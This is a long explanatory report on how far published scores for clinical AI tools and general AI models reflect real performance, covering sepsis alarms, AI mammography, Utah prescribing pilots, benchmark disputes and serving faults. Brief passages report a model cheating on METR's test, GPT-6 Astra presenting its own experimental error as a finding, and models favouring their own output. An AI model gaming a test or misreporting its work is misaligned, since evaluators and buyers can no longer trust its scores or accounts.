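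Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, avoided the problem by testing first. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the new version on about 250,000 past encounters at the system's hospitals. They then ran it for five and a half months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89, which again matched Epic's claims.

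In the silent test, the number of sepsis cases and the model's measured performance also varied with the definition of sepsis. The same records contained 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, for which the model's AUC was 0.89; 3,881 under a federal surveillance definition, for which it was 0.85; and 2,366 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality, for which it was 0.94. A hospital that buys the alarm to improve its Medicare quality scores therefore needs a different figure from one that wants to find infections early.

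### When the prediction is scored

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics at one o'clock. At two, a model that treats antibiotics as a sign of sepsis raises the patient's risk score. An evaluator who counts that score will credit the model with a correct prediction, although the doctor has learned nothing from it.

Epic's original model did use antibiotics as a predictor. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, which measured the effect in 77,000 hospitalized adults. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood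 culture.

The new version largely avoids this weakness. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by one to three points at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors also often order when they suspect sepsis.

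Results also depend on whether the evaluator counts patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. When counting by patient, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if it never did. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. This method ignores false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, which also helps the model because it has little time to raise a false alarm about them.

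Counting each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, lowered the AUC to 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. When the team simulated a common remedy, muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

The method of counting may not explain the whole drop, because these hospitals used the version without local training. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained version's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.84 when the researchers switched from counting patients to counting predictions.

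### Why a figure may not transfer to another hospital

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves alone. Even if both stay the same, the share of false alarms depends on the base rate, meaning how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients. If *p* is the base rate, then

share of alerts that are false = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) + sensitivity × *p*].

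Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 patients and use an alarm with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 6% | 2% |
| Patients with sepsis | 600 | 200 |
| Patients correctly flagged | 360 | 120 |
| Patients falsely flagged | 940 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 72% | 89% |

Staff at Hospital A find one real case for every 3.6 patients they check, while staff at Hospital B find one for every 9.2. A nurse at Hospital B could reasonably conclude that the alarm is worse there, although it is equally accurate at both hospitals.

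In practice, sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals too. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of their four sites so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, with these results:

| Health system | Base rate among patients analyzed | Score that triggers an alert | Specificity | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 87% |
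| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 74% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 75% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 80% |

MetroHealth had the lowest base rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were false than at Michigan because the model's specificity was much higher at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in the hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Similarly, research on the original version found that it did worse at centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

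The new version's usefulness also depends on how quickly a hospital gets blood counts. Its scores in the first hour are unreliable without one, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory may therefore get no useful warning for many of its patients, and the AUC does not reflect this because it excludes such cases.

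### A randomized trial of AI in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this practice with one in which an AI helped to find suspicious areas and sorted the images by whether they needed one radiologist or two. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

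The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next one. This is a stricter test than counting cancers found at screening, because an AI could raise that count by flagging slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met that standard. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

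The evidence on detection was stronger. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. If the two methods were equally good at finding cancer, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

Many of the researchers work at Lund University. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centers and the Swedish government funded the work. The AI's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, is not among the listed funders.

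The trial measured how well radiologists screened women with the AI's help, while the sepsis validations measured only how well a model predicted. An accurate alert does no good if staff ignore it or would have acted anyway. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's alarm improved patients' outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. But it compared different periods and relied on billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because greater attention to sepsis added milder cases to the count.

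The disadvantage of a trial like the Swedish one is that it takes a long time. Almost five years passed between the first enrollment and publication, partly because interval cancers can take two years to appear. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint's Transpara. A clinic that buys Transpara today should ask which version it will get, and what evidence shows that a later version is at least as good. The trial's baseline also differs from that of clinics in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

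### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

A regulator that doesn't want to wait five years can let a product treat a few patients under close supervision and relax the supervision if the results are good. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Since 2024 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive state rules temporarily for companies that accept monitoring.

In January 2026 Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in Utah for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. It covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In October Utah approved a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with subscriptions starting at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.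 Nolla's AI can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not handle severe acne.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal in advance, for 250 patients | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients |
| 2 | A physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients |
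| 3 | Physicians check a random sample | Physicians check a sample each week |

In the first stage, physicians can catch errors before they reach a patient. But even if they find no dangerous prescriptions among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Rare harms would probably appear only later, when supervision is lighter.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were, or whether the clinicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's. Nolla's chief medical advisor is also on the physician team that oversees the pilot, so an independent check has to come from outside that team.

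Early data from the State of Utah provide a more useful comparison for Doctronic, showing that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. The state also removed one drug from the list and arranged for a third party to validate the reported data. In October 2026 it announced further partnerships with outside evaluators (Utah Department of Commerce, *Commerce News & Announcements*, 2026).

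In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have new side effects or need a different dose, and objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill, that Doctronic had to report monthly, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time if it missed safety benchmarks. This was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each refill. The department wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" before moving on, but it gave no figure for this.

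### Regulators, laboratories and local tests

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises several questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it is sold, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. The FDA has authorized at least one other company's AI tool for predicting sepsis, so federal review of such products is possible. But a hospital could not learn from a single national review how often an alarm will be wrong on its own wards.

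Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally. An editorial published with the 2021 study had urged hospitals to employ data scientists to do this testing, much as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients.

That is realistic for a system the size of Mass General Brigham, which has nine hospitals and its own digital health staff. Its two smallest hospitals together saw only 102 sepsis cases during the silent test. A hospital with that many cases could measure the alarm's sensitivity only to within about ten percentage points.

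A shared laboratory that tested each new version for many hospitals would help small hospitals most, because it could pool their cases and spread the cost. But it could not choose the alert threshold for each hospital, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Each hospital would still have to run the alarm silently on its own patients before switching it on.

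## OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and the meaning of published scores

A company choosing a general-purpose AI model usually relies on benchmarks and leaderboards, because it has nothing like a hospital's patient records to check the model against. Vendors run many of these tests themselves and announce the scores along with the model. In 2025 outsiders challenged two prominent results. OpenAI's o3 scored much lower on a mathematics test than the company had suggested, and Meta took second place on a leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that it had not released.

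### o3's score on FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. The benchmark's first three tiers range from undergraduate to research level, according to Scientific American. Epoch later added a harder fourth tier.

OpenAI announced o3 the following month. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then available solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, while o3 could solve more than 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer questions, as opposed to the computing used to train it. The figure surprised even Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that he expected o3 to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

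OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own results, in which the model scored only about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Computing power probably explains much of the gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December score came from a version of o3 with more computing power than the released one, and calls 25% a likely upper bound. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch later found. Extra computing power allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts, and repetition alone can raise a score a great deal. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The smaller and weaker o3-mini solved 20% of FrontierMath in eight tries, and 32% when it could run Python code, which is higher than o3's 25% in December.

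The model had also changed. According to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025), OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. This was a reasonable choice, since customers generally want quick answers, but it meant the December score was for a model they could not buy.

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Epoch named differences in the testing process as another possible cause. These could include the harness, the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts. Nobody has published how much the harness affected o3's score, but a newer case shows how large the effect can be. In 2026 the Arc Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the model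 scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Both scores are correct, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the higher one.

Epoch had also expanded its question set from 180 problems to 290, but this can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the old set means 45 solved problems. If all 45 stayed in the new set and o3 failed every added problem, it would still have scored 15.5%.

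The comparison was misleading because it set an unreleased model, running on a great deal of computing power, beside products that customers could already use. None of this suggests that OpenAI invented the 25%, and Chen did mention the unusual settings.

### OpenAI's role in the benchmark

OpenAI had also helped pay for FrontierMath. Its funding became public only when the company announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had written the benchmark's problems under confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

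Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians. He said, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material and that Epoch had kept a separate set of problems private.

The worry in such cases is contamination, meaning that a model's training data include the test questions. Outsiders cannot verify a company's promise not to train on the questions, and the company could benefit from them without breaking that promise. It could use them to choose between versions of a model or to improve its harness, and the score would then rise more than the model's general ability in mathematics did. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either with FrontierMath.

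The usual remedy is to hold out questions that the developer has never had access to. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on equally hard held-out ones, contamination is a likely cause. But a small held-out set can reveal only a large difference. If a model solves 25% of such problems on average, its score on a set of 50 has a margin of error of 12 points either way, so a score of 15% would prove little.

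Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, made this kind of comparison for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. It extended the public benchmark with held-out tasks and scored models on both versions.

| Model | Public benchmark | Held-out extension | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
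| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower every score without any contamination. Greater difficulty less easily explains why Fable 5 came last of these five on the public tasks and first on the held-out ones. Developers may have tuned the other four models more closely to the public tasks, or the new tasks may happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor also has a commercial reason to emphasize the limits of public benchmarks.

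Besides contamination, a model can get an undeserved score by cheating during the test. Such cheating made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol inconclusive.

The o3 scores are now out of date. Epoch has since audited FrontierMath and corrected errors in 42% of its problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose as a result, so the old version had understated what models could do, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier when Epoch ran it in June 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to Latent Space; OpenAI rounds the figure to 98%. Developers will need a harder test to tell the best models apart in mathematics.

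### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as an academic project, a visitor types any request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie. The site has no answer key that could leak, because visitors write the requests and judge the responses themselves.

The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. If models A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the probability that a visitor prefers A is

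*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points to winning 53%. The site chooses the ratings under which the votes it has received are most probable. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the method infers that A would usually beat C, even if A and C have never been compared. The ratings are reliable only if preferences are this consistent and if each model's published results are a fair sample of how it performs.

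When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, among the highest on the site, for its Maverick model. But the rating belonged to what Meta called an experimental chat version, which it had optimized for conversation. Readers could find this qualification if they knew to look for it, as with LexisNexis's "linked" citations. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customized to appeal to voters.

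Meta had also tried many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million Arena votes and 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test unreleased models under false names and then publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, and ten that Google tested. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The study found none from academic laboratories.

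Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the paper discloses this. They began looking into the site after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than rival models did. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the analysis, but the statistical problem they describe exists regardless of who points it out.

### The best of 27 variants

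Even if all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good, their ratings would have differed, because each rating depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 ratings typically falls near the 98th percentile, so on average it will be about two standard deviations above the true value.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the Arena without disclosing that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. The margin of error on each rating was about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The highest-rated of 27 identical models would therefore have a rating about 22 points too high on average.

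A lucky gain of 22 points would give a model only about 53% of the votes against an otherwise equal model. But it could move the model up several places, because scores can be very close together. In the experiment, four models fell within a gap of 17 points.

Companies usually submit variants that differ from one another, which increases the gain from choosing the best one. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, they were rated 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. If the true quality of Meta's variants had a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the random error in their ratings, the highest rating would be about 2 × √(11² + 11²), or 31 points, above the average variant. Half of that lead would come from higher quality and the rest from luck.

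The paper's simulations imply larger gains, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It gives an increase of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. An estimate based on the margins of error is smaller and probably safer.

The half of the lead that is due to luck disappears if the Arena collects new votes after the model's release. The other half remains, but it reflects what Arena visitors like, which may not be what a buyer needs. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of requests that resemble those on the site. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but had little benefit on other tasks. A company that tests many variants also gets more of this data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received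 about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

The Arena rejected the charge of favoritism. It replied that any company could ask to test models privately, and that accepting more submissions from one company was not unfair to another. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. This is reasonable for a ranking that people use to choose a product, but it doesn't address the selection effect. Readers can discount a model's score only if they know it was the best of 27.

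After the Llama 4 dispute, the Arena revised its policy to make rankings easier to reproduce. It later promised that when a company had tested many variants at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until new votes came in, which should remove most of the luck from the rating. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that the Arena permanently publish every private score and set a public limit on how many variants a company could test, such as three at a time. Publishing every score would also fix the problem with Vals AI's legal reports, from which vendors could withdraw after a poor result.

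### Developers' scores on a science test

Epoch AI checked whether vendors' scores on GPQA Diamond are as unreliable as these two disputes might suggest. GPQA Diamond is a version of the difficult multiple-choice science test that Stanford HAI used as its example. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer, with the results of its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
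|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare, though an overstatement smaller than about four to six points would not have counted as significant.

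Averaging across models gives a tighter limit on how much developers might have overstated their scores. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the published scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a margin of error of about two points. Developers may therefore have overstated these scores by up to three points on average, or not at all. Even three points is far less than the 15-point difference between the two o3 results.

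Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA, a science benchmark, is also close to Epoch's. Outsiders could roughly reproduce this score, even though the Arena rating Meta advertised for the same family of models was for an unreleased version.

However, a rerun cannot detect contamination. If a model had memorized the answers to GPQA, the developer and Epoch would get the same inflated score. Epoch also looked at only one test and one model per developer, and it chose models it already had results for.

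Its finding does agree with an earlier review, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations. Chan wrote that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but that the headlines and comparisons often mislead. For example, OpenAI advertised 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the rival models on the same chart were tested without that prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released a better version. Despite this weak comparison, Chan thought Claude 3 was slightly the better model in use.

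### Epoch's test on its own work

Even a correct score from a fair comparison may be a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI has tried to measure this directly by giving AI models work that its own staff do. In a small first trial in early 2026, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three real tasks, and they failed all three.

In a larger test in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

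Epoch graded the models' output against lists of requirements that it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A person may still have had more than 35% of the work left to do, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the output for every task if a person had submitted it.

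One error shows why grading by hand was useful. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check for a finished experiment and a written conclusion could easily have passed this work.

The next round, on November 17, included newer versions of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Yet the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. None of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing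 ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a buyer should not let a model grade its own work.

The 17-point gap may be partly because a single index number doesn't show a model's different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. It had set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Most benchmarks also use clearly defined questions, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse when a task was open-ended or called for judgment.

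The gap is also uncertain, because a test like this contains few tasks. Suppose there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied across them with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then probably be real, but its true size could be from about 2 to 32 points.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the scores. In October it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test useful for finding what they still can't do, but it lowers the average score and hides some of their progress.

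A different set of tasks can also reverse the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found the model poor at software engineering. The two results don't contradict each other. A research institute that needs charts and short reports has reason to prefer Fable 5.2, while a chip designer may do better with Astra.

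No benchmark of this kind comes close to covering a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three others, including GDPval, and found their tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a digital job from start to finish.

### Wrong numbers and wrong questions

Wrong numbers account for a fairly small part of the gap between vendors' claims and the evidence in these cases. The clearest errors came from the people running the tests. FrontierMath contained faulty problems, which lowered scores, and the Arena's rules allowed companies that tested many variants to get higher ratings by luck. Developers' own GPQA scores were right to within a few points. Contamination could be a larger source of error, but there is no good public estimate of its size.

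Most of the gap comes from accurate numbers that measure something other than what the buyer needs to know. OpenAI's 25% measured what o3 could do with unusual amounts of computing, but a customer needed to know what the released model would do at its normal price. Meta's rating measured how much Arena visitors liked a version that nobody could download. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differs by 37 points depending on the harness, and the 63% is more relevant to a buyer who uses the model with ordinary tools.

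Vendors could close much of this gap by publishing, with each score, the exact model version, the harness, the computing used per question, the number of attempts, and the number of variants tried before choosing one. An outside laboratory could then rerun the test under the same conditions, and a lower result would count against the claim itself. Even then, the 17-point difference in Epoch's test would remain, because both models' benchmark scores could be accurate and Epoch would still prefer one model's work.

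## Whether the system tested is the system being sold

A published score describes one configuration of a product at the time of the test. A customer who signs up a month later gets whatever the vendor is serving by then, often under the same name. The vendor may have replaced the weights, rewritten the hidden instructions or cut the time the model spends reasoning. A company that hosts the model may have compressed its weights, or may be sending some requests to a cheaper model. Software faults can also make answers worse without anyone intending it. An outsider sees only the answers, which vary from one request to the next even when nothing has changed.

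### Changes behind an unchanged name

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could exclude the most probable next word.

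The effect depended on where a customer bought access. The second and third faults did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. Anthropic's tests missed all three, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident closed on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

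Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different set of problems with the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make answers faster. A bug then made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour. Finally, Anthropic added a hidden instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. Judging by the dates in the announcement, someone using Opus 4.6 with default settings had five different versions of the product in 47 days.

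| Dates in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Discarded its earlier reasoning | Instruction to be brief | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium | No | No | 22 |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium | Yes | No | 12 |
| April 7–9 | High | Yes | No | 3 |
| April 10–15 | High | No | No | 6 |
| April 16–19 | High | No | Yes | 4 |

Anthropic announced the change in effort inside the product, but most users kept the new default. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. None of this affected customers who used the same models through the programming interface (API). A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API would have found nothing wrong and would have been wrong to reassure Claude Code users on that basis.

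A vendor may also switch models on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automatic monitors detect signs of suspicious hacking in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI routes those requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. OpenAI has a good reason for this safeguard, but it can spoil a test, because security researchers measuring the model's hacking skills are among the people most likely to trigger it. They could end up publishing GPT-5.2's score under the newer model's name. At first, only an early test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, though API logs showed which model had answered. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns some users that a request needs extra safety checks and lets them choose whether to retry with a faster, possibly weaker model.

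Faults in serving models still occur. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident report, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, covering three of its API services. The first notice did not give a cause or the share of requests affected. Anyone who had benchmarked the model that morning had reason to rerun the test.

### One set of weights, many hosts

When a developer releases a model's weights, many companies can sell access to the model, and each chooses its own hardware, software and settings. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, compared hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a competition mathematics exam. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%.

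Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a common open-source program for serving models. That version ignored customers' requests for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. Microsoft fixed this, and five days after the first report Azure's score was 93.3% too.

Artificial Analysis (2026) has since built a regular index of such differences. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, and gives the reference and each host the same tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. A host's score is its average result as a percentage of the reference's. The table shows six hosts' 2025 exam scores alongside their autumn 2026 index scores, which come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

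| Host of gpt-oss-120b | Exam score, August 15, 2025 | Exam score, August 20, 2025 | Share of reference accuracy, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

The two columns use different measures, so they do not show how much any host improved or declined. But a buyer who chose Together AI over Amazon because of the 2025 scores would have reason to reconsider. Price is also a poor guide to accuracy. Amazon, Azure, Nebius and Together AI all cost $0.35 per task, with accuracy between 81% and 104% of the reference, while CoreWeave matched the reference for about $0.07.

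Compressed weights are only one cause of these gaps. Some hosts limit output length and cut the model off before it finishes reasoning. With another open model, GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest limits scored half the reference score or less on the science questions. Other hosts mishandle tool calls, the formatted requests a model makes to have software run a search or a calculation. On the tool-use test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference copy.

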